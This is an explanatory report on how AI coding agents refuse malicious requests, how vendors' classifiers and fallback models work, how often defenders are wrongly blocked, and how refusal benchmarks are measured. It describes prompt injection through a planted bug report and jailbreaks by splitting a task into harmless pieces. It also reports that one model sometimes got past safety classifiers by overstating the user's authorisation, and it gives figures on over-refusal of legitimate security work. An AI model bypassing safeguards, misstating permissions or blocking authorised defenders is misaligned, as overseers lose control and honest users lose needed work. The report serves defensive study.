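# Refusals in AI coding tools and the security of the code they write

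## How AI-written code reaches users, and where harm can enter

AI coding tools write software from instructions in ordinary language. The first widely used ones completed a line or function that a programmer had begun. Many programmers now hand whole tasks to a coding agent, an AI system that reads a program's source files (its codebase), edits them and runs commands until the task is done. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall. Nobody has measured the share across the industry, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

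A tool that can write a backup program can also write ransomware, which encrypts a stranger's files and demands payment. Vendors therefore add guardrails, meaning any mechanisms in a coding product intended to stop harmful requests, outputs or actions. Some developers train the model to decline certain requests, and some guardrails are separate filters around the model. Guardrails sometimes fail, so a product may write malware (software built to do harm) even when its vendor's policy forbids it. This difference between policy and practice is the refusal gap.

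Much of what can go wrong with AI-written code begins with a request that no sensible policy would decline, and some of it begins with a refusal, so a wide refusal gap does not necessarily mean insecure software. It is easiest to see where harm enters by following one ordinary feature from start to finish.

### From ticket to release

Suppose a small online shop wants to let customers download their old invoices. Someone writes a ticket (an entry in the team's list of work) and assigns it to a coding agent. The agent receives the ticket's text and any standing instructions the team keeps in a configuration file in the repository, which stores the code and its history. This is the first point where guardrails can intervene, though they should not do so for this ticket.

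Next the agent looks for the part of the codebase that deals with invoices, writes a function that takes an invoice number and returns a PDF, runs the shop's tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Agents work with access to files, the command line and the web. eu-LISA's *Generative AI in Software Development*, a 2026 report from the EU agency that runs large IT systems for justice and security, treats that access as a new kind of risk. A programmer can reject a bad line suggested by an autocomplete tool, but an agent can delete a file, or send one to an outside server, before anybody has looked at its work. One precaution is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its commands away from live systems. Devin and GitHub Copilot's coding agent, two of the products that eu-LISA describes, can run in a cloud sandbox.

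Hardly anyone writes PDF software from scratch, so the agent installs a package, which is code that somebody else has published for reuse. The package becomes a dependency of the shop's program, and it probably has dependencies of its own. A program's software supply chain is all the outside packages, tools, build systems and people it relies on.

Until recently, npm, the standard installer for JavaScript packages, let a package run scripts automatically on the developer's machine during installation, so a malicious package could do harm even if the program never used it. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced the end of that default. Version 12 skips such scripts unless the project has explicitly approved them, and it writes the approvals into a file that the team is supposed to keep with the code. Trent's *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use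 in 2026* (2026) reports that version 12 became generally available on 8 July 2026. A malicious package can still do damage later, when the shop's program runs it, and an agent with access to the command line may be able to approve the scripts itself unless the team prevents it.

When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the codebase that goes to review before anyone merges it into the main code. Reviewers mostly read the diff, meaning the changed lines. The spread of agents is easiest to count at this step. GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, reports in its annual *Octoverse* (2026) that the share of its pull requests that started as an agent's first draft rose from 17% in March to more than 40% in September 2026. Agents started 110 million pull requests that month. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million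 pull requests*, explains that these figures count pull requests, not lines of code, and include only the agents that GitHub could detect, so the true share may be higher. The figures also don't measure the quality of the software, as EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes.

A colleague reads the invoice change and can accept it, ask for revisions or reject it. Automated checks usually run alongside this review. Static analysis inspects source code for known kinds of flaw without running it, and dependency checkers look for packages that are outdated or have known problems. Agents seem to have put human review under strain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that reviews took longer and more changes needed revision once firms adopted agents.

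The team then merges the change and releases a new version of the shop. Suppose the agent's function checks that the customer has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to them. Anyone with an account can then change the number in the web address and read a stranger's name, address and purchases. The feature works and the tests pass, but the shop has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

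Security specialists label such flaws with CWE and CVE numbers. A CWE number identifies a type of flaw in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The missing ownership check is CWE-639. A CVE number identifies one published flaw, so that everyone who runs the affected product can find out whether they need the fix. The shop's private mistake has a CWE type but would normally never get a CVE number, though a similar mistake in a package that thousands of shops install probably would.

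### Declining bad requests and writing safe code

No guardrail failed in the invoice example. Nobody asked for anything harmful, and the model had no reason to decline. The shop ended up with a data leak all the same. Researchers have separate tests for these two kinds of failure, and most of the confusion about AI coding tools and security comes from reading the result of one test as if it were the result of the other. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a systematic review of thirteen sets of test prompts, set out the difference. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems inside coding tools.)

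In a refusal evaluation, testers concerned about deliberate misuse ask the model for working malicious software, such as a Python program that records everything typed on a computer and saves it to disk. They judge each response only on whether the model refused or complied.

Vulnerability evaluations give the model routine programming tasks, so refusal is rarely relevant. Testers examine the model's code for exploitable flaws, either by static analysis or by running it, and commonly label the flaws by CWE type. The danger is that an honest programmer will unknowingly ship an insecure program.

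Specialists also confuse refusing malicious requests with avoiding vulnerable output. Young and Moody found that a substantial fraction of the benchmarks that their makers describe as "code security" work, including CodeSecEval and SecRepoBench, measure only whether a model avoids flaws when it answers harmless requests. When the two reviewers read full papers to decide what belonged in their review, every disagreement between them was about which of the two a set of prompts tested.

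A model's score on a refusal test is a poor guide to its score on a test of code security. A model could decline every malicious request that testers send and still leave the ownership check out of the invoice function, while a model with no guardrails might write that function perfectly. The same careful training may improve both kinds of behaviour, but showing this would require running both tests on the same models. Without those results, a report that a coding model often complies with requests for malware can't be used to estimate how many flaws the model leaves in a shop's website.

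Neither test measures over-refusal, which means blocking or declining a legitimate request. A model that refused every request would get a perfect refusal score and produce no vulnerable code, but it would be useless. Any fair account of guardrails therefore has to count over-refusal too.

### Four routes to harm

Harm can reach people by four routes, which differ in who, if anyone, intends it and in how much a better refusal would help.

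On route A, a malicious user gets a harmful program, for example by asking a coding agent for an app that hides on a former partner's phone and forwards the messages. Better refusals help directly here, because vendors designed refusals for this case and refusal evaluations measure it. How much they help is less certain, because the user may find a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that makes its guardrails fail), switch to a different model, or buy a finished program from someone else. Unlike the invoice feature, the spying app needs no colleague's approval, and a code review would be pointless because its author wants it to do harm. Route A can give attackers more or better tools to use against other people's software, but it does not put flaws into that software.

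Route B involves an honest user and a dishonest third party. The shop's developer asks the agent to fix a bug that a member of the public has reported, and the report contains a sentence telling AI tools to upload the shop's password file "for diagnosis". This is prompt injection, which means placing text in material that an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. eu-LISA attributes the weakness to the fact that language models take instructions in natural language, the same form as the documents, web pages and bug reports they process. Each outside tool or data source that a team connects to its agent gives attackers another way in, and one compromised connection can affect several systems.

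Better refusals are a partial defence on this route. The model may recognise that uploading a password file is a bad idea, whoever proposes it. But the planted sentence could instead ask the agent to install a particular package, which agents routinely do for good reasons. That instruction looks harmless, and the only thing wrong with it is who gave it. Many of the remedies in eu-LISA's report therefore lie outside the model, including sandboxes, limits on what the agent can access and checks on the tools that a team connects to it. The report also describes CaMeL, a framework that works out from the user's own request what steps the task involves and how data should move between them, then has a conventional program enforce security rules on those steps. CaMeL does not change the language model, and its protection does not depend on the model's judgement about which sentences to obey.

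The invoice function is an example of route C, in which an honest request gets insecure code. Refusal can't help here, because a stricter guardrail would either let the request through with the flaw or block it and leave the shop without its feature. Improvement has to come from models that write safer code and from the review and scanning that follow. Route C also includes cases in which an attacker exploits the model's error. For example, models sometimes name packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish malware under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. These cases belong to route C because the user was honest and nobody steered the agent into the error. Any honest pull request can contain a flaw of this kind, so the adoption figures matter more for route C than for route A.

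The security advice in eu-LISA's report covers routes B and C, as well as the confidentiality of source code and other data that developers send to cloud-based tools. It does not cover users who ask for malware, which makes sense because the report is addressed to an organisation that wants to use coding tools safely and does not expect its own staff to request malware. Debates about refusal tend to start with the malicious user, which may be one reason the two discussions so often fail to address each other's concerns.

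In Route D, the guardrail itself causes harm by refusing a defender, which leaves a flaw unfixed. Suppose a customer has told the shop about the invoice problem. The developer asks the agent for a short script that logs in as one customer and tries to fetch another customer's invoice, to confirm the flaw now and check the repair later. The guardrail may block the request because a thief would want the same script, but refusing the developer protects nobody. Many requests in security work are dual-use in this way, meaning that they are useful to both attackers and defenders.

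A better refusal therefore means something different on route D, where more refusals make things worse and only more accurate ones help. A vendor could refuse more accurately if, for instance, it had some evidence of who is asking and whether the system under test belongs to them. When the two requests are worded identically, a filter that sees only the wording cannot tell them apart, and making it stricter reduces harm on route A but adds to it on route D. How much harm it adds depends on what people do after a refusal. A determined thief has every reason to rephrase the request or try another tool. The shop's developer could do the same, or write the script by hand, but may move on to the next ticket instead.

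## How coding products decide what to refuse, and whom they block by mistake

The shop developer's request for a script to confirm the invoice flaw has to pass several guardrails. Two companies have described theirs in some detail: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and the coding agent Codex. Both combine safety training with filters. A request that a filter stops may go to a weaker model, and repeated suspicious requests can trigger extra checks on the whole account. Security professionals who prove their identity can get some restrictions lifted. Both companies admit their filters block some legitimate work.

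### Safety training and safety classifiers

Safety training changes the model that writes the code so that it refuses certain requests itself. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a developer writes a detailed policy, derives example data from it, and trains the model to refuse what the policy forbids. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests to steal login credentials, for example, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

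Training can make a model refuse too much, but current Claude models seldom do so without separate filters. The evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on tests and risks published with the model. The two are the same model with different filters. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser ones and is mostly for vetted customers. In a test without the production filters, the model declined none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. It declined 0.34% when the standing instructions of Anthropic's chat product were added. The requests covered sixteen policy areas, so the test is only a rough guide to coding, but it suggests that most wrongful blocks on these models come from the filters.

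Those filters are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter has two stages. A probe, a simple detector that monitors the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything that seems related to cybersecurity to a separate language model for a second check. The filter uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Presumably the probe goes first because it needs little enough computation to run on everything. The weakness is that the language model never checks a harmful request the probe misses.

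Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, including imitations of the jailbreaks it worries about most, and then on attacks that other AI systems generated. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because they make widespread abuse possible.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and material from connected services. So a programmer might trigger a block without typing anything suspicious, for example by asking an agent to tidy a folder that contains a report on an old attack. A classifier can also stop an answer partway through.

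While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that in rare cases the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task. It sometimes did this by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

### Four categories and a safety margin

For the classifiers of Claude Fable 5, the model it released in June 2026, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

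| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging ransomware, spyware and other malware; supply-chain compromise; evading antivirus software; moving stolen data to an attacker's machines | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; gaining extra privileges on a system; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
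| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; fixing simple or known flaws; translating code into safer languages; installing patches; taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits activities that are far more useful to attackers than to defenders, even though security teams regularly carry out a few of them. High-risk dual-use work, by contrast, is routine for penetration testers, whom companies hire to try to break into their systems. It is legitimate when the system's owner has authorised it, but a classifier cannot verify that from the request. Fraud, game cheating and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets fall outside all four categories, though separate classifiers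 cover some of these.

The shop's developer has two requests. The first, to add the missing ownership check, is plainly benign because it repairs a known flaw. The second, for a script that fetches another customer's invoice, is harder to classify because it could count as an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or as a test of the repair. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5.1 allows requests for fixes and for tests that verify them, so the developer would probably do better to ask for a test.

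When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic wanted to block only searches for flaws that other available models could not find. That rule must have been hard to enforce, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it. Anthropic adopted a simpler rule in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a less powerful model than Fable. Anyone may look for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships. Fable 5.1 follows the same rule. The reasoning is that defenders normally have their own source code and attackers often don't. This reasoning applies less well to open-source packages, since an attacker can download their source code as easily as the maintainer can.

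Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around the forbidden area. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users but accepted that so it could offer the model's other abilities widely. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because one that gets a request just past the boundary may only reach harmless work.

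### Why most blocks fall on honest users

A classifier typically scores each request on how harmful it looks, and the company chooses the threshold at which blocking begins. Suppose 10,000 security-related requests arrive in a day, 100 of them from malicious users. The scores of malicious and legitimate requests overlap, because some attackers word their requests innocently and some honest programmers need to write about exploits. The figures in this table are invented, but the pattern is general.

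| Block at a score of | Malicious requests blocked | Honest requests blocked | Honest share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 70 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 59% |
| 60 or more | 95 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 91% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 60 blocks 25 more malicious requests and 891 more honest ones, or about 36 honest requests for each extra malicious one. At 60, the classifier blocks one honest request in ten, but 91% of the requests it blocks are honest because honest requests are so much more common. If a fraction *p* of requests is malicious, and the classifier blocks a fraction *r* of the malicious requests and *f* of the honest ones, the honest share of all blocked requests is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*]. If ten requests in 10,000 were malicious instead of a hundred, 99% of the requests blocked at the same threshold would be honest.

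The lower threshold may still be the right choice if one successful attack would do more harm than hundreds of interruptions. But moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a classifier that separates the two groups better, or proof of who sent the request.

Anthropic's billing rules suggest that it mistakenly blocks cybersecurity requests more often than requests in biology and a few other areas. It charges for some requests that its classifiers for those other areas block before any answer appears, and says its false positive rates are lowest there. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage.

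### Fallback to a weaker model

Instead of refusing a flagged request outright, a coding product can send it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all send requests about offensive security techniques to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with its own safeguards. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic put the fallback rate at under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. That figure covers all users, but Anthropic warns that people who use Fable for routine security tasks should expect high fallback rates.

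The user sees a notice and the name of the model that wrote the answer. In Anthropic's own products, including Claude Code, the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The filter may then act again, because the message that triggered it is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that a block pauses the work and they can edit the message or choose another model. Developers who build their own tools on Claude have to set up fallback themselves. Otherwise, the model stops and returns a code giving the reason, which an unattended agent needs to be able to handle.

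Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes narrower rules for Opus 5 and the newer Opus 5.5. Both models also fall back to Opus 4.8 for writing exploits, penetration testing and searching compiled programs for flaws. Users can still use both for secure coding, including scanning source code.

OpenAI used a similar arrangement when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Its classifiers rerouted suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills. OpenAI acknowledges in *Cyber Safety* that the system might occasionally flag legitimate work, or work unrelated to security. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced the automatic switch with a delay. Codex displays a notice that the request needs additional safety checks, then either continues or reports that it can't show the content. Users who don't want to wait can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna,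 which is faster and less capable, but Codex does not make that switch silently.

### Account checks and verified access

Requests that look innocent individually can together look like preparation for an attack, so OpenAI and Anthropic also consider the account. On GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, a high volume of recent requests that OpenAI's systems consider risky can trigger additional checks on everything the account sends, even requests unrelated to security. The checks end after a while, but new risky activity prolongs them. A penetration tester could therefore find that security work one day slows down website design the next. OpenAI had earlier planned to move mostly to checks on individual requests, but the GPT-5.6 rules combine those with account-level checks. Anthropic analyses usage afterwards for patterns of misuse, and for Opus 5 and 5.5 it is adding signs of an account's trustworthiness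 to the factors it considers when deciding what to refuse.

Verifying users gives a provider information that the wording of a request can't. When OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, it pointed out that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone patching software or someone planning to attack it. The programme relaxes some refusals for people and organisations that pass an identity check. It is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, and gives access to specialised cybersecurity models.

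An individual who applies for Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device used to sign in. Red is for approved businesses, with a few exceptions. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both from November 2026, refuse less only for Red customers. An independent researcher with Blue access can use those models but gets the same refusals as ordinary users, and has to choose an older model such as GPT-6 Sol to get fewer. Approval has no effect until the customer enables Daybreak for the work in question. OpenAI also forbids customers to build Daybreak into products for outsiders.

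Anthropic's counterpart is the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's October announcement, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), divides it into three tiers covering Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models, although Anthropic's help page for the Opus models lists Opus 5.5 as unavailable in the programme. Its November release announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), invited organisations with beneficial security projects to apply for Mythos 5.2. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), specialists accept closer monitoring in exchange for models without the usual filters, but Anthropic promises only fewer blocks.

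### What wrongful blocks cost defenders

Route D, in which a refusal leaves a flaw unfixed, depends on how often guardrails stop defenders and on what happens next. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the frequency. It analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work, so the researchers counted every refusal as an error. Of the three 2024 models studied, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

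The models refused requests containing any of eleven words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times as often as other requests (30.5% against 11.2%). They refused most often when students asked for help hardening a system, which means locking down its settings (43.8%), or analysing malware (34.3%). They never refused to help analyse logs.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students indicated that they had permission, with a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized", compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers often pose as security researchers. Campbell's team then removed the claims from the refused requests and tried again, which lowered the refusal rate for all requests that had originally included such phrases to 13.7%.

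Some of the gap in refusal rates may reflect differences in the tasks rather than the vocabulary. Campbell and colleagues describe the neutral requests as equivalent in meaning to the ones with security-sensitive words, but their percentages fit a comparison with all the other requests in the collection, many of which were presumably for easier or safer tasks. The most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a sensitive word and a claim of authorisation, seems to rest on only about ten requests, judging by the other percentages. If the team retried only refused requests, chance alone would have turned some refusals into answers, because models don't always respond to the same request in the same way.

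The method of counting refusals is another problem. The researchers used software that searched each response for phrases such as "potentially malicious". A helpful answer that identified a potentially malicious file would have counted as a refusal, and such answers are especially likely in malware analysis. When three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand, they found refusals in 35%, while the software had found them in 50%. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are better read as upper limits.

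Anthropic reports in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the newer Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Accepting such a claim when it is false helps attackers, which is the opposite mistake from blocking legitimate users.

*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence of over-refusal. The researchers had five coding agents look for flaws in 13 Android apps and build exploits for them in an isolated test environment. Claude Code refused in 25.0% of its runs with Opus 4.8 and 42.4% with Opus 5, even though the researchers had Anthropic's verified access for security work. They saw no refusals in the available transcripts of the other three agents, which combined the open-source tool OpenCode with two OpenAI models and the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

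Anthropic's scheme classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, so its policy would have been to refuse these requests from an ordinary customer. Verification should have exempted the researchers, but often didn't. In 51 of the 66 refused runs, the agent produced nothing after the refusal. In 11 of the 66, the agent still submitted a working exploit, because it had saved one before the refusal or carried on afterwards. The work also had defensive value. Building and running the benchmark revealed 23 previously unreported flaws, and nobody can tell how many more the refused runs would have found. The apps' maintainers have so far confirmed 12 of the 23 and patched seven of those 12.

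Neither study shows how the refusals affected anyone's security. Campbell and colleagues mention comparing each student team's refusal rate with its competition score, which might have shown whether refusals weakened the defence, but they report no result. Students could also have rephrased a refused request. The researchers worry more about autonomous agents that defend a network, which may fail silently after a refusal and leave a system exposed while reporting the job as done.

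When a request to Fable is wrongly blocked, most programmers get an answer from a weaker model, and nobody appears to have measured whether this makes their code less secure. Anthropic reports in the system card for Fable 5 that, with this fallback, the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, which cover skills an attacker would want, such as developing exploits. To measure the effect on ordinary code, researchers would have to give Fable the same programming tasks with and without fallback, then count the security flaws in each set of code.

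The difference might be small, since Opus 4.8 programs well and a stronger model does not automatically write safer code. But the requests that trigger the filter by mistake tend to mention passwords, permissions or known flaws, so the weaker model may get the work in which an error matters most. It also gets the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

### Fewer blocks, and patches without access to the model

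Secure coding belongs to the benign category, but Fable 5 sometimes treated it as a threat. The problem got worse when Anthropic restored the model on 1 July 2026, after a US government order led to its suspension in June. Anthropic had added a classifier to stop a particular way around the safeguards, and acknowledged at the time that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

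Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, had classifiers that would block significantly fewer purely defensive cybersecurity sessions than Fable 5's, though more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic measured this by sampling cybersecurity-related sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, having a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and checking how often each newer model's classifiers would block them. Anthropic had kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it was better at cybersecurity. In October, Anthropic described its generally available models as blocking most security work and was still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding.

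A larger change came with Fable 5.2 in November. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 55% fewer blocks overall than with Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The company says its safeguards are no weaker than before.

The fall in blocks is good evidence that fewer honest users are being blocked, but it can't confirm the claim about robustness. In the invented example above, the lower threshold produced 1,085 blocks, of which only 95 were on malicious users. A 60% reduction would remove 651 blocks, so at least 556 of those removed must have been on honest users. Because so few of the blocks were on malicious users, a classifier that had begun to miss half of the attackers would show almost the same fall. Checking whether the classifier still catches attackers requires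 testing it on known malicious requests.

Anthropic also gives defenders the results of its strongest model without direct access to the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it argues that the greatest danger arises when users can steer a model directly. A product that returns only a security alert or a suggested patch gives them much less to misuse. In Claude Security, for example, a customer chooses a codebase, Mythos scans it in the background, and the customer receives a list of flaws with their CWE types, severity ratings and proposed repairs. A person has to review and approve every patch.

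This avoids the problem of judging intent from wording, because the customer cannot ask for an exploit. Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2 and is open to companies outside the verification programme, but they need Anthropic's Enterprise plan, which a small online shop may not have. Anthropic is working with security companies to put Mythos inside their products on similar terms, and it has set aside $35 million in usage credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. The shop's developer still doesn't get the script, though a scan might well find the missing ownership check and propose a repair.

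### Judging requests by their technical content

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, argue that companies should instead base refusals on what users ask the model to do and ignore what they say about their purposes. One of their examples is a request to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request when its introduction was openly malicious and complied when the introduction was different, although the requested actions were identical.

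Their framework rates each request on five dimensions:

- **Offensive action contribution** is how much of an attack the model would carry out.
- **Offensive risk** is the harm that the attack could do.
- **Technical complexity** is the level of expertise that the answer would demonstrate.
- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often honest people make such requests.

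The first dimension is easiest to see in a series of requests about the same program. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning it for common security flaws contributes a little. If the model also writes an exploit for each flaw, it does the main technical work of an attack. If it also finds vulnerable targets on the internet and runs the exploits against them, it does nearly all the work.

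A company can turn the ratings into rules that suit its tolerance for risk. The strictest sample policy in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Experts rated the password search as a moderate risk with limited defensive benefit, so this policy would refuse it however the user introduced it. More permissive policies use all five dimensions and can also distinguish requests that standard catalogues of attack techniques put in the same category. For instance, making a script run whenever someone logs in to Windows is a common administrative task, whereas making software load every time a Cisco network device starts is rarer and harder to detect.

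Under such a policy, the students in the cyber defence competition would not have been penalised for mentioning their permission, and attackers would gain nothing by falsely claiming it. Campbell and colleagues instead argue that models should consider intent and authorisation, which are explicit and auditable in real security work. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because authorisation can be recorded in a form that a company can check, rather than just claimed in a prompt.

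The proposal has practical difficulties. Linder and colleagues relied on human experts for the ratings and do not say how a product could produce them automatically for each request. The experts sometimes disagreed, especially about how often legitimate users would make a given request, because each had worked with different systems.

The framework also examines one request at a time, so an attacker can split a harmful project into pieces that each look harmless. Testers whom Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards did this in ten sessions, asking for fixes, tests and small utilities without revealing the goal. They built a working exploit in four of the sessions, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

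Technical content doesn't distinguish the shop's developer from the thief either, because both want the same script. Linder and colleagues suggest combining their framework with tiers of verified access, so that a company could allow the script for users who have proved their identity and refuse it to anonymous users. That would help the developer only if a small shop could pass verification and the products then honoured it more reliably than Claude Code did for the MobileCybench researchers.

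## How often coding models refuse malicious requests

Researchers test whether a product declines what its vendor's policy forbids by sending it malicious requests and counting the refusals. Published refusal rates for models that write code range from less than 1% to nearly 100%. Some models do refuse more often than others, but much of the spread comes from how researchers built the tests.

### How a refusal test works

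Testers give a model or coding agent a set of prompts it should refuse, and a judge labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance. The judge is now usually another language model, but it can also be a person or a program that searches for phrases typical of refusals. The refusal rate is the share of prompts whose answers are labeled as refusals.

Some researchers instead report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model produced the harmful result. This rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because a model that doesn't refuse to write a virus can still produce a program that does nothing.

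Small prompt sets give imprecise refusal rates. If a model would refuse half of all malicious requests, a test with 160 prompts will usually give a rate within about eight percentage points of 50%. In a test with ten prompts, a single answer changes the rate by ten points.

Every test also depends on its creators' view of what a model should refuse, which may differ from the vendor's. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* proposes criteria for refusal and applies them to agents that attack web systems. Six of the eight leading models in the study never refused to look for vulnerabilities in real systems. However, Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 allowed some scanning of publicly accessible systems, and a model that follows such a policy can still fail a test with stricter criteria. A low score is evidence of a fault in a model's refusals only if the vendor has said that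 its product declines the request.

### Thirteen sets of prompts

The review by Young and Moody covers thirteen sets of prompts released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives results for five of them.

| Prompt set | Requests | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 short instructions about malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation | Seven general models, including GPT-4 | Safety-trained models refused nearly 100% |
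| RMCBench | 473 requests for malicious code | 11 models | Average refusal rate of 28.71% |
| CIRCLE | 1,260 requests for code that uses up a machine's processor, memory or disk | Seven commercial models that run the code they write | o4-mini refused 7.1%, GPT-4.1 refused 0.5% |
| MOCHA | Requests for 13 types of malware, in single messages and longer conversations | 20 models | Average refusal rates of 13.0–54.5% for closed models and 2.5–49.0% for open ones |
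| JAWS-Bench, text-only part | 182 requests for malicious code | Seven models inside a coding agent | The agents accepted 61% on average |

Most AdvBench prompts do not ask for code, and the two research teams tested different models, so the first two rows do not show that models became far less careful between 2023 and 2024. Young and Moody chose not to average the rates across the thirteen sets, because an average would have no clear meaning.

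Even similar refusal rates can mislead. JAWS-Bench took its 182 text prompts from RMCBench, which had found an average refusal rate of 40.36% on that part of its set. The agents in JAWS-Bench accepted 61%, which implies that they refused 39%. But JAWS-Bench used different models and a different judge, and it found that putting a model inside an agent raised the attack success rate by a factor of about 1.6. Safer models in a riskier setting could have produced almost the same refusal rate.

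Only two of the thirteen sets cover supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker corrupts a package or tool that other software relies on. RedCode has some prompts about software dependencies, and ASTRA has about 60 on supply-chain attacks among its 1,995. This thin coverage makes it harder to tell whether refusal gaps make ordinary software less secure. Keystroke recorders and ransomware, which most of the sets cover well, harm the people whose machines they reach, whereas a poisoned package can get into every program that installs it. A model could have a high refusal rate on most of these sets without being tested on requests for poisoned packages.

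Developers can also train their models on published prompts, which might raise the scores without making the models much safer in general. With MOCHA, though, much of the improvement seems to have carried over to other tests. Training models on a separate part of the set raised refusal rates by up to 36% on similar prompts and by up to 32.4% on other researchers' tests.

### How the judge changes the result

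None of the thirteen sets comes with a statistic showing how far independent judges agreed on which answers were refusals. The usual one is Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement between judges with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of pairs of judges who gave an answer the same label, averaged across answers, and *P*ₑ is the share expected if the judges had assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

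Suppose pairs of judges agree 90% of the time. If half of all their labels are "refused", chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is a respectable 0.8. If the model complies with nearly everything, so that 95% of the labels are "complied", chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa falls to about −0.05. Kappa is therefore least informative for models that refuse almost everything or almost nothing, and researchers need to report the percentage agreement too.

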